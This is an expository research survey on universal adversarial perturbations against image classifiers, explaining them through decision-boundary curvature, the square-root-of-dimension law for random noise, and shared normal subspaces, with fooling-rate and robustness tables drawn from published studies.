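# Decision-Boundary Curvature and Shared Subspaces as Explanations of Universal Adversarial Perturbations

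## Universal perturbations and the geometry needed to explain them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too faint for a person to notice, that alters the output of a machine-learning classifier. Most adversarial perturbations are computed for a single input and have little effect on others. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that changes the predicted label of almost any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such patterns exist for the leading image classifiers of the time. They proposed a geometric explanation in which the surfaces that separate classes are alike near different images, so a step that crosses the surface near one image tends to cross it near others.

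Their comparison with random noise used CaffeNet, a convolutional network that is modelled on the 2012 AlexNet design and sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network receives each image as a list of 154,587 numbers (227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each). The size of such a list is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. An average ImageNet image has a norm of about 50,000. The universal perturbation had a norm of 2,000, a typical change of about 5 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 255. It changed the label of 85.6% of the validation images, none of which were used to compute it. Random vectors of the same norm changed the label of about 10%.

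Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested three less arbitrary vectors: the perturbation for one random image, the sum of the single-image perturbations over their whole working set, and the mean ImageNet image. At comparable norms, all three did far worse than the universal perturbation. So neither size alone nor adding up single-image perturbations explains the effect.

### The classifier, its boundary and the shortest way across

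A classifier is a function f that takes an image x, a point in d-dimensional space, and returns one score for each class. The predicted label k(x) is the class with the highest score. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues define the decision boundary between classes i and j as the set of points z where the two scores are equal, f_i(z) = f_j(z). This equation removes one dimension, so the boundary is a curve in two dimensions, a sheet in three dimensions, and a surface of 154,586 dimensions for CaffeNet.

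The minimal perturbation r(x) is the shortest vector that takes x to the boundary (strictly, the label changes an infinitesimal step beyond it). Its length is the distance from the image to the boundary, and its direction is perpendicular to the boundary at the point it reaches. Much of the later theory depends on this perpendicularity, which follows from a simple geometric argument. If a sphere centered at x grows until it first touches the boundary, the two surfaces must share a tangent plane at the point of contact. If they met at an angle, part of the boundary would lie inside the sphere, closer to x than the supposed closest point. Since r(x) is a radius of the sphere, it is perpendicular to the shared tangent plane and therefore to the boundary.

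The same result follows algebraically. Let class i be the label of x, and write F(z) = f_j(z) − f_i(z), so that F is negative at x, zero on the boundary and positive beyond it. If r minimises ‖r‖² subject to F(x + r) = 0, then r must be a multiple of the gradient ∇F at x + r, and a gradient is perpendicular to any surface on which its function is constant. The direction perpendicular to a surface is called its normal, so the vector r(x) gives both the distance from x to the boundary and the boundary's normal at the contact point. Both versions of the argument assume that the boundary is smooth at that point.

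Nobody can solve this minimisation exactly for a deep network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an approximate method, DeepFool. Their distances are therefore upper bounds on the true ones.

A vector v is a universal perturbation with norm limit ξ and tolerated failure δ if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where P is the probability over images x from the natural distribution. In the CaffeNet experiment ξ was 2,000 and δ came out at about 0.14. The share of images whose label changes is the fooling rate, and that is how Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, define it in their survey. The term has since drifted. In the sequel to that survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Akhtar, Mian and colleagues define it as the share of adversarial images on which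 the prediction is wrong. Under the later definition a photograph that the network misclassified from the start counts as fooled even if v did nothing to it. Only the first definition tracks boundary crossings, so it is the one that matters for geometry.

A universal direction is a weaker notion that requires only that either +v or −v change each image's label. The difference appears even in the simplest classifier, a flat boundary between two classes. A long enough step along the normal carries every image on one side across the boundary and pushes the images on the other side further from it. If the classes are balanced, a single vector therefore fools at most half the images, while a universal direction can fool all of them.

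The procedure that produced the 2016 perturbations starts from v = 0 and goes through a set of images. For each image x, if x + v still has the same label as x, the procedure computes the shortest extra step from x + v across the boundary and adds it to v. If v is then longer than the limit ξ, the procedure shrinks it to length ξ. It repeats the pass until the fooling rate reaches the target. The set held 10,000 images, about ten per class. The procedure does not search for the smallest possible v, so a universal perturbation exists at norm 2,000, but a shorter one may exist too.

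### Universal perturbations against random noise

The norm of the random noise needed to change an image's label grows as √d times the image's distance to the decision boundary, because a random vector in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any one direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate this product at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, which is ten times the norm of their universal perturbation.

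They infer that the orientations of the boundary near different images must be related in some way. If the orientation near one image had nothing to do with the orientation near another, or with the distance to the boundary, the normals would point in all directions evenly and no vector v could be better placed than any other. The best universal perturbation would then be about as long as random noise, but it is about ten times shorter.

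Raw pixel norms are awkward here because they depend on image size and the scale of the colour values, so it is easier to state every norm as a multiple of the distance to the boundary. For CaffeNet, √d is about 393, so the figure of 20,000 implies a typical distance of about 51. Dividing the other norms by 51 converts them to multiples of this distance.

| Vector | Norm in pixel values | Norm in distances to the boundary |
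|---|---|---|
| Minimal perturbation r(x) | about 51 | 1 |
| Universal perturbation | 2,000 | about 39 |
| Random noise that changes a typical label | about 20,000 | about 393 |
| Average image | about 50,000 | about 980 |

These figures are approximate. The √d law gives only the order of magnitude, and the distance to the boundary differs from image to image. Random noise at 39 units still fools a tenth of the images, presumably because they lie unusually close to a boundary. The theorems in the 2017 *Analysis* set the distance to exactly 1 for every image, a simplification that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe as easy to remove.

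In this unit, the universal perturbation has length 39, and that length is what needs explaining. It is much larger than 1, so a universal perturbation is an inefficient way to fool any particular image, but it is much smaller than 393. If the boundary near an image is flat, a vector of length 39 crosses it when its component along the normal is at least 1, so its angle to the normal must be at most about 88.5 degrees. A random vector's angle to the normal is typically within 0.15 degrees of a right angle. The universal perturbation therefore needs to tilt only slightly towards each normal, but it must do so for most images at once, and with the right sign.

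On CaffeNet, the perturbation's fooling rate was 85.4% on the working set, from which it was computed, and 85.6% on the validation set, so it exploits something common to natural images in general. The validation set is needed because merely fitting the working set could, in principle, produce a short vector without any shared geometry. If 10,000 images have flat boundaries and mutually perpendicular minimal perturbations of length 1, the sum of those perturbations reaches all 10,000 boundaries. Its length is √10,000 = 100, well under 393, but it would do nothing special to a new image.

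### Transfer, variety and newer networks

An explanation should cover transferability as well as the size of v. Akhtar and Mian stress that transferability, which concerns whether a perturbation works across networks, is separate from universality, which concerns whether it works across images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested transferability on six architectures, limiting the change to each colour value to 10 instead of limiting the Euclidean norm. A perturbation that used the full allowance everywhere would have a Euclidean norm of roughly 3,900, so the rates in the table are not directly comparable with the ones above. Each row gives the network on which they computed the perturbation, and each column gives the network on which they tested it.

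| Fooling rate (%) | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 74.0 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| VGG-F | 71.8 | 93.7 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| VGG-16 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8 | 46.2 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 84.0 |

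Every perturbation is less effective on networks other than the one it was computed for, but its fooling rate never falls below 39%. Transfer is strongest between similar architectures, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, or CaffeNet and VGG-F. Other networks trained on the same images therefore share much of the structure that one network's decision boundaries have in common.

A single network also has many universal perturbations. When the group ran the procedure on GoogLeNet with the images in five different orders, it got five different perturbations. The normalized inner product of any two did not exceed 0.1, so they were at least 84 degrees apart. The group also retrained VGG-F on images that carried perturbations from a pool of ten, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. After a second round of this retraining, the rate was 80.0%,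 so the network evidently still had many other weak directions.

Finding a weak direction takes little data. Using only 500 images, fewer than one per class, the procedure found a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images.

All six networks date from 2012 to 2016. Attacks on networks of that generation have since improved. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, report an average fooling rate of 95.9% over five such networks at the limit of 10, compared with 82.5% for the original procedure. They also computed perturbations on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have replaced convolutional networks in much of the field. The best of these perturbations fooled the five convolutional networks at an average rate of 54.6%, so perturbations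 can transfer between quite different designs.

Newer models remain vulnerable. CLIP models learn to match images with captions from the web, and many systems that combine vision and language use their image encoders to process images. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed one perturbation, with a limit of 12 out of 255, against a pool of 64 CLIP encoders and then tested it on nine encoders outside the pool. On average, ImageNet accuracy dropped by 63.4% of its clean value, a relative loss that is not directly comparable to the 85.6% for CaffeNet. The severity depends on training. Among networks of the same ResNet-50 design, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, found drops of 50% after ordinary supervised training and 38% after MoCoV3, a self-supervised method.

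The contrast with random noise also persists in newer models. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), a single perturbation transferred across several transformer-based models for tissue images, while random noise of the same magnitude had a negligible effect on all of them. These newer results show that the phenomenon still occurs, but they measure performance rather than boundary geometry. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined that geometry in 2017 for CaffeNet, VGG-16 and two small networks, LeNet and NiN.

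### Shared subspaces and curvature

The decision boundary near one image could resemble the boundary near another in its normals or in how it curves. Describing either similarity requires a few terms.

A subspace is a flat set through the origin, such as a line or a plane in three dimensions. In d dimensions, it can have any number of dimensions m up to d. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the part of the vector that lies in the subspace, like the shadow a pencil casts on a tabletop lit from directly above. The shadow is almost as long as the pencil when the pencil lies nearly flat, and very short when it is nearly upright. A random vector in high dimensions has a projection onto an m-dimensional subspace of about √(m/d) times its length, which is 2.5% for m = 100 in CaffeNet's input space. Chance is therefore a poor explanation if the normals from thousands of unrelated photographs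 all have long projections onto the same 100-dimensional subspace.

A shared subspace would also explain why there are many different universal perturbations and why they transfer between networks. A hundred-dimensional subspace can hold a hundred mutually perpendicular vectors, so many different perturbations could lie in it, and retraining against ten of them would leave most of it unchanged. If two networks have similar subspaces, a perturbation from one should work on the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues make both arguments, but for a subspace of directions in which the decision boundary curves, not for one spanned by the boundary's normals.

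Singular vectors can be used to find such a sheet. For a set of arrows starting at the origin, the first singular vector is the direction onto which the arrows' projections have the largest sum of squared lengths. The second is the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each singular value is the square root of the corresponding sum. Arrows arranged like the ribs of an open fan lie in a plane, so they have two sizeable singular values and a third of zero. Arrows arranged like the spines of a sea urchin have three of about equal size. The normals of a flat boundary between two classes all lie along one line, so they have only one singular value above zero. For a deep network, the leading singular vectors of many normals span the normal subspace, S_f.

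Normals describe the boundary only at the points where r(x) reaches it. To follow the boundary further, we can intersect it with the plane through x that contains r(x) and another direction v. The intersection is called a normal section, and it reduces a surface of 154,586 dimensions to a curve that can be drawn on a page. If x is at the origin, r(x) points up with length 1, and the perpendicular direction in the plane points right, the curve passes directly above x at height 1 and is level there.

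Whether a sideways step reaches the decision boundary depends on the boundary's curvature. If you stand one metre from a flat wall and walk at right angles to the shortest line to it, you never reach it. Inside a round room you do, because the wall curves towards you, which is positive curvature. Outside a round tower the wall curves away from you, which is negative curvature. In a space of many dimensions, a boundary can be flat in some directions, positively curved in others and negatively curved in others at the same point. A saddle, for example, curves up from front to back and down from side to side.

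The Hessian H puts a number on the bending. It is the d-by-d table of second derivatives of F, and for a direction v of unit length the quantity vᵀHv is the rate at which the slope of F changes along v. For a direction v tangent to the boundary, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, write the curvature at a boundary point z as

κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / ( ‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖ )

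Dividing by the gradient converts a change in score into a displacement of the boundary. With F negative at x, as above, a positive κ means that the boundary bends around the image. At a sideways distance t, the boundary's height above x is approximately 1 − ½κt², so a purely sideways step meets it at t = √(2/κ). For that distance to be 39 units, κ must be about 0.0013. A circular wall with the same curvature would have a radius of about 760 metres and would look straight to someone standing one metre away.

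The calculation applies the quadratic formula out to 39 times the distance to the boundary, which is far for a local approximation. If the formula does hold that far, curvature has an advantage over shared normals as an explanation. The height depends on t², so −v crosses the boundary as readily as +v, which removes the sign problem that limits universal directions when the boundary is flat. A direction in which the boundary bends around most images would give a universal perturbation even if it were perpendicular to all their normals.

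## How much random noise a classifier withstands

A universal perturbation is short only compared with random noise, which must be about ten times longer to change a typical label for CaffeNet. That comparison rests on the √d law. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard derived the law for linear classifiers, which have flat boundaries, in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended it to curved boundaries, and to noise that is partly random and partly controlled by an attacker, in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016).

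### Flat boundaries

An affine classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The score of a rival class minus the score of the image's own class is then F(z) = w·z + b, where the vector w is perpendicular to the flat boundary F = 0. A step of length t along a unit vector v changes F by t(w·v). To reach the boundary, the step has to make up the whole deficit |F(x)|, so

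t = |F(x)| / |w·v|

The shortest such step runs parallel to w and has length |F(x)|/‖w‖, which is the length of the minimal perturbation r. With n = w/‖w‖ for the unit normal, the step in any other direction is

t = ‖r‖ / |n·v|

If n·v has the wrong sign, the step has to go along −v instead of v. Fawzi and colleagues accept either sign, so their random noise is the single-image counterpart of a universal direction.

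Now let v be a random direction. Rotating the coordinate system does not change the distribution of v, so we can take n as the first axis, which makes n·v the first of v's d coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. A typical value of |n·v| is therefore about 1/√d, and the step has to be about √d times as long as r. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet networks, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388.

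Random noise of norm 2,000 moves a CaffeNet image only about 5 pixel units along any given normal to the decision boundary. That is roughly a tenth of the typical distance to the boundary, so the noise fools few images.

Semi-random noise gives an attacker some choice. Chance picks a subspace S of dimension m, and the attacker then looks for the shortest label-changing vector r_S inside it. With a flat boundary, the best vector in S points along the projection of n onto S. If Pn is that projection, then

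‖r_S‖ = ‖r‖ / ‖Pn‖

Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace is statistically the same as projecting a random vector onto a fixed subspace, such as the one spanned by the first m axes. So ‖Pn‖² behaves like the sum of m of the d squared coordinates of a random unit vector. That sum averages m/d, so r_S is about √(d/m) times as long as r. The ratio is √d when m = 1 and falls to 1 when the attacker can use the whole space.

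The factor √(d/m) falls sharply when an adversary can choose the perturbation within even a small random subspace. With m = 0.01d, or 1,505 dimensions out of 150,528, the factor is √100 = 10, compared with 388 for pure noise. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a classifier with short minimal perturbations is also vulnerable to noise that is overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial.

For CaffeNet, the universal perturbation is 39 times as long as the distance to the decision boundary, and the factor √(d/m) equals 39 when m is about 100. For a typical image, a random subspace of only about 100 dimensions therefore contains a label-changing vector as short as the universal perturbation. This vector differs from image to image, however, and the √(d/m) law does not explain why a single vector would change the labels of nearly all images, as a universal perturbation does.

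### The theorem and its constants

The sum of m squared coordinates fluctuates around its average. Fawzi and colleagues bound the fluctuation with an inequality from a standard proof of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections. For an affine classifier with L classes, and for any failure allowance δ, they prove that

√ζ1 · √(d/m) · ‖r‖ ≤ ‖r_S‖ ≤ √ζ2 · √(d/m) · ‖r‖

with probability greater than 1 − 2(L + 1)δ, where

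ζ1 = 1 / ( 1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m )

ζ2 = 1 / max( δ^(2/m)/e , 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m))) )

Neither constant depends on d, and both approach 1 as m grows. At δ = 0.05, they lie between 0.8 and 1.3 for m ≥ 250. The table gives the bounds for d = 150,528 and δ = 0.05, with norms in multiples of the distance to the boundary.

| Dimension m | √(d/m) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
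| 1 | 388 | 120 | about 12,800 |
| 10 | 123 | 75 | 273 |
| 250 | 24.5 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| 1,505 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 10.5 |

At m = 1 the upper bound is about a hundred times the lower one. Some of this gap comes from slack in the proof, but most of it reflects real variation between directions, because a single random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary. By the normal approximation, one random direction in twenty needs a step longer than 16√d times the shortest distance to the boundary, and one in twenty needs a step shorter than 0.51√d times that distance. This variation averages out when the noise can be chosen from a random subspace with many dimensions. So √d gives only the order of magnitude for pure random noise, while √(d/m) is nearly exact for semi-random noise with a few hundred dimensions.

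For a fixed δ, the guaranteed probability, 1 − 2(L + 1)δ, falls as the number of classes L grows. This is because the lower bound fails if any rival class is unexpectedly close within S, and the proof adds up the chances of this over all classes. With 1,000 classes and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed probability is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A guarantee of 95% needs δ of about 0.000025. At m = 1,505 this widens the range only slightly, to between 9.2 and 11.0. At m = 1 the upper bound rises to about 66,000 times √d, which is too large to be useful in practice.

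### Curved boundaries

A deep network's boundary can be curved, so Fawzi and colleagues need to limit how much it bends. They measure curvature for the boundary between two classes at a time. At each point p on the boundary, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary at p and fits entirely inside one class region, do the same for the other class, and keep the smaller radius. The smallest such radius over the whole boundary is q, and the curvature is κ = 1/q. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, so its curvature is zero. A boundary made of well-separated spheres of radius R has curvature 1/R.

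This κ is stricter than the curvature of a normal section, which describes the bending in one direction at one point. A single sharp bend anywhere on the boundary determines κ for the whole boundary. A narrow passage can do the same. If a class region is a thin slab between two parallel flat sheets, only small balls fit inside it, so κ is large even though neither sheet bends.

The proof uses balls to simplify the geometry. For the upper bound, suppose a ball of radius 1/κ lies inside the rival class's region and touches the boundary at the point closest to x. Any perturbation that reaches the ball has crossed the boundary, so the worst case is a boundary that coincides with the ball's surface and bends away from x. For the lower bound, the ball lies on x's own side, and the worst case is a boundary that bends around x. In both cases, taking a plane through x and the ball's center reduces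 the problem to finding where a line from x meets a circle. The proof then compares the distance to the circle with the distance to its tangent, for which the affine theorem already holds.

The comparison works only while the line actually meets the circle. If the boundary bends away from x and the line leaves at too wide an angle, it passes the ball without touching it, and no amount of noise in that direction is sure to change the label. To rule this out, the theorem requires

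κ‖r‖ ≤ (0.2/ζ2) · (m/d)

Under this condition, the affine bounds still hold with an extra factor of 0.875 on the lower bound and 1.45 on the upper bound, with probability greater than 1 − 4(L + 2)δ. The condition must hold for every rival class within 1.45√ζ2 · √(d/m) times the distance to the nearest boundary, with that class's own distance in place of ‖r‖. Corners where three classes meet are not a problem, because the condition applies to each pair of classes separately.

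The numbers here are calculated from the formula and do not appear in the paper. For d = 150,528 and δ = 0.05, with m = 0.01d, ζ2 is about 1.10 and the condition allows κ‖r‖ up to about 0.0018. This imposes the strong but not absurd requirement that balls with a radius about 550 times the distance to the boundary fit on both sides of the boundary everywhere.

At m = 1, ζ2 is about 1,090 and the limit falls to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to balls with a radius of about 800 million distances. If we assume the typical distance for CaffeNet, image space is only about 2,000 distances from corner to corner. Across that span, a boundary with the maximum permitted curvature would deviate from its tangent plane by about 0.002 distances. The condition therefore requires the boundary to be practically flat across all of image space. Making the probability meaningful for 1,000 classes lowers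 the limit further, to below 10⁻¹⁶.

Much of this strictness comes from ζ2, which has to cover the rare directions that run almost parallel to the boundary. But even a typical random direction reaches the tangent plane only after moving sideways by about 388 times the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is a ball that curves away, the direction is certain to meet it only when κ‖r‖ is below about 1/(2d), or 3 × 10⁻⁶. For pure random noise, the nonlinear theorem therefore gives no guarantee that plausibly applies to a trained network. Support for the √d law in networks has to come from measurements, or from a weaker assumption than a limit on the worst curvature.

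Many networks also have decision boundaries that aren't smooth. Their units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, so the boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at creases. No ball can touch a crease from its inner side, so κ is infinite by the strict definition. The theorem can describe these networks only if we treat the creases as gentle bends.

### The 2016 measurements

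To test the √(d/m) law, Fawzi and colleagues computed the minimal perturbation and the shortest perturbation in a random subspace for 1,000 random samples per network, drawing a new subspace for each sample. They used a method similar to DeepFool for both. They divided the measured ratio of the two norms by √(d/m), so a value of 1.00 matches the prediction exactly. The table gives the mean and standard deviation. LeNet appears twice, once trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and once on small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10).

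| m/d | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| 1/16 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.02 ± 0.03 |
| 1/36 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
| 1/64 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 |
| 1/100 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

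The means stay between 1.00 and 1.10, even though the formula has no adjustable constant. The large spread on MNIST is mostly due to chance. A digit image has 784 pixels, so m/d = 1/100 leaves only about eight dimensions, and even a perfectly flat boundary would produce a standard deviation of about 0.33. On ImageNet the same fraction leaves 1,505 dimensions, and a flat boundary would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.02. The measured values of 0.06 and 0.08 are larger, so chance alone does not explain them. The cause could be curvature, competition between classes or errors in the search for the shortest vector.

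The table stops at m/d = 1/100, so it does not cover pure random noise (m = 1). The paper illustrates that case with one image, a cauliflower that VGG-F labels as an artichoke after each of three perturbations. The random noise is plainly visible, the semi-random noise with m = 10 is much fainter, and the minimal perturbation is fainter still.

Fawzi and colleagues also built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", so it was not truly random. Its d/m was about 228, for which the law predicts a perturbation about 15 times the minimal one. Adding a combination of these words to an image made the classifier label it as a pineapple, though the change was invisible to the eye.

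They infer from the law's accuracy that the networks' boundaries have limited curvature. Because κ is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, they drew the boundary in two-dimensional slices through randomly chosen samples instead of measuring κ. Each slice contained the minimal perturbation and one random direction. The boundary was nearly straight in these slices except at corners where different classes met. For VGG-F on ImageNet, the curvature of the drawn curve satisfied the theorem's condition at m = 0.001d, which at δ = 0.05 means that κ‖r‖ was at most about 0.00014.

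The slices support a narrower claim than the theorem's assumption. They show how much the boundary bends along a few random directions at a few points, whereas κ is the worst case over the entire boundary. A boundary that bent sharply in a few directions would look just as straight in a random slice and could follow the √(d/m) law just as well, since a random subspace contains little of any particular direction. Moosavi Dezfooli's doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (2019), shows other slices in which the boundary bends strongly, so low curvature along random directions can coexist with the high curvature that the theory of universal perturbations requires.

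A network with a flat decision boundary can still be nonlinear. Moosavi Dezfooli draws highly nonlinear functions whose zero level is a straight line. The scores may vary in complicated ways on either side of the boundary, but the √d law depends only on where they are equal.

### Other norms and other kinds of noise

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, replaced the curvature condition with one better suited to pure random noise. They call a boundary locally approximately flat at x if, within some radius η of x, it lies between two planes parallel to its tangent plane. One plane is closer to x than the tangent plane and the other is further away, each by a fraction γ of the distance from x to the boundary. The bounds for flat boundaries then hold with extra factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ, as long as η exceeds the length of the noise.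 The boundary need not be smooth, so it can have creases. The results also hold if the boundary lies between the planes only with high probability, which allows for a few strongly curved directions.

They also changed the measure of robustness to how large the noise must be before a given share ε of random draws changes the label, rather than how far one must move in a single random direction to change it. The new measure avoids the problem of nearly parallel directions, which made the upper bound at m = 1 so loose.

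Their first family of noise comes from balls in different norms. The ℓp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its entries' absolute values. At p = 2 it is the Euclidean norm, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the size of the largest entry. For noise spread evenly over an ℓp ball, the noise needed is, up to constants that depend only on ε, the ℓp distance to the boundary times

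d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1

At p = 2 this factor is √d for every classifier. For other values of p it depends on how the normal w is spread over the pixels. At p = ∞, where noise changes every pixel independently within fixed limits, the factor is 1 if the classifier uses a single pixel and about 0.8√d if w points in a random direction. For a random w at p = 1, where the noise concentrates on a few pixels, the factor grows as √(2d ln d), which is nearly 5√d for an ImageNet-sized input. So random noise remains far weaker than a minimal perturbation under the per-pixel limits that most attacks on ImageNet networks use, provided that the normals do not favour a few pixels.

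The second family is Gaussian noise with an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the noise varies in each direction and how its entries vary together. With the total variance fixed at 1, the factor becomes

‖w‖₂ / ‖√Σ w‖₂

Noise that varies equally in all directions again gives a factor of √d. Noise with more of its variance along w gives a smaller factor, which falls to 1 if all the variance lies along w.

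Franceschi and colleagues tested the ℓp formula on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and then on VGG-19 with 200 ImageNet images, using ε = 1.5%. They fitted a single constant, 0.72, on the digits and kept it for VGG-19, where the formula closely predicted the noise level for every p they tried. This tests pure random noise on a deep network more directly than the 2016 paper does.

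Franceschi and colleagues then applied the formula to quantization, which rounds pixel values to a few levels and so adds roughly uniform noise. For 8,000 ImageNet images, the predicted number of bits was close to the number VGG-19 needed to keep its label, and most images kept their label down to about 3 bits. The prediction was less exact for Gaussian noise that affected only nearly white pixels. Over 30,000 images, the ratio of noise to distance mostly lay between ½√d and 2√d, but it exceeded the upper limit for images with many white pixels. They suspect that white pixels often belong to the background and therefore correlate with the boundary's orientation, so that w was no longer a random direction relative to the noise.

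### Later tests

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran the argument in the opposite direction and predicted the distance to the boundary from errors under noise. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value causes errors on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image. If the boundary is flat, its distance from the clean image must be

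distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. A typical noise vector in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image has length 5.54, more than 20 times as much.

For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they found the noise level σ that gave a 1% error rate for each test image, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the distance predicted for a flat boundary. Individual images varied more. For one CIFAR-10 image, the predicted distance was 0.081 and the search found an error at 0.159, while for one ImageNet image the figures were 0.246 and 0.189. The largest systematic difference was in a network trained on adversarial examples, whose boundaries were further away than predicted from its errors under noise.

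Part of the argument needs no assumption about curvature. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all error sets with the same error rate μ in the noise, a half-space leaves noisy images furthest from an error. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the boundary. The inequality does not limit the distance from the clean image, which is the distance the √d law describes.

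A high tolerance for random noise is therefore weak evidence of safety. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) shows this in image networks that remain stable under large random noise but fail under small adversarial attacks, so random sampling does not detect the weakness.

The √(d/m) law has also held on a later architecture. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST. They confined the attack to a random m-dimensional subspace and recorded its success rate at each perturbation limit. The success curves for different m were quite different, but they nearly coincided when each Euclidean limit was rescaled by √(m/d). When the limit applied to each pixel separately,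 the right factor was m/d. Both factors follow from a two-class linear classifier. The pattern held only partly for the ℓ1 norm.

ResNet-50 is still a convolutional network. The evidence for transformers, such as the negligible effect of random noise on the pathology models, is coarser and does not test how the required norm depends on m. Godfrey and colleagues also used only random subspaces, and they expect an attacker could do better with particular subspaces of the same dimension.

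## Flat boundaries whose normals share a subspace

The short label-changing vectors in a random subspace differ from image to image. A subspace containing the boundary normals of most images would be more useful, because a single random vector from it could cross many boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such a subspace in CaffeNet in 2016 and a year later proved a theorem about what it would imply.

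### The matrix of normals

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the minimal perturbation r(x) for each image in the ImageNet validation set, divided it by its length, and made the result one column of a matrix:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ , … , r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ]

Each column of N is the unit normal of the boundary near one image, and the singular values of N show how evenly the normals spread over the input space. If the columns are drawn at random from the unit sphere, the singular values fall off slowly. For 50,000 random columns (the size of the validation set) in CaffeNet's 154,587 dimensions, random-matrix theory predicts that nearly all the singular values lie between about 0.43 and 1.57.

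CaffeNet's singular values decayed much faster than those of the matrix of random columns. The group inferred that most of the normals lie in a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions, called the normal subspace S_f.

The decay alone does not show how much of a typical normal lies in a subspace of a given size. Every column has length 1, so the squared singular values add up to n. The sum of the first k squares, divided by n, is therefore the average squared length of the normals' projections onto the first k singular vectors. Call this average s. A bound that Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, prove for gradient directions works for any set of unit vectors and turns the average into a statement about most images. Let p be the share of images whose normal has a projection of length at least α. Each of these images adds at most 1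 to the average and each of the others adds less than α², so s ≤ p + (1 − p)α². Rearranged, this gives

p ≥ 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − α²)

If a subspace holds 90% of the unit normals' squared length on average, at least 87% of the normals have a projection onto it of length 0.5 or more. If it holds 50%, at least a third of them do.

The group did not report s for any particular number of dimensions. In Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis, the vertical axis of the singular value plot ends at 5. A hundred singular values of 5 would account for only 2,500 of the 50,000 units of squared length, or 5%. So either the leading values exceed 5 and are not shown, or the first 100 directions account for only a small part of the normals' squared length.

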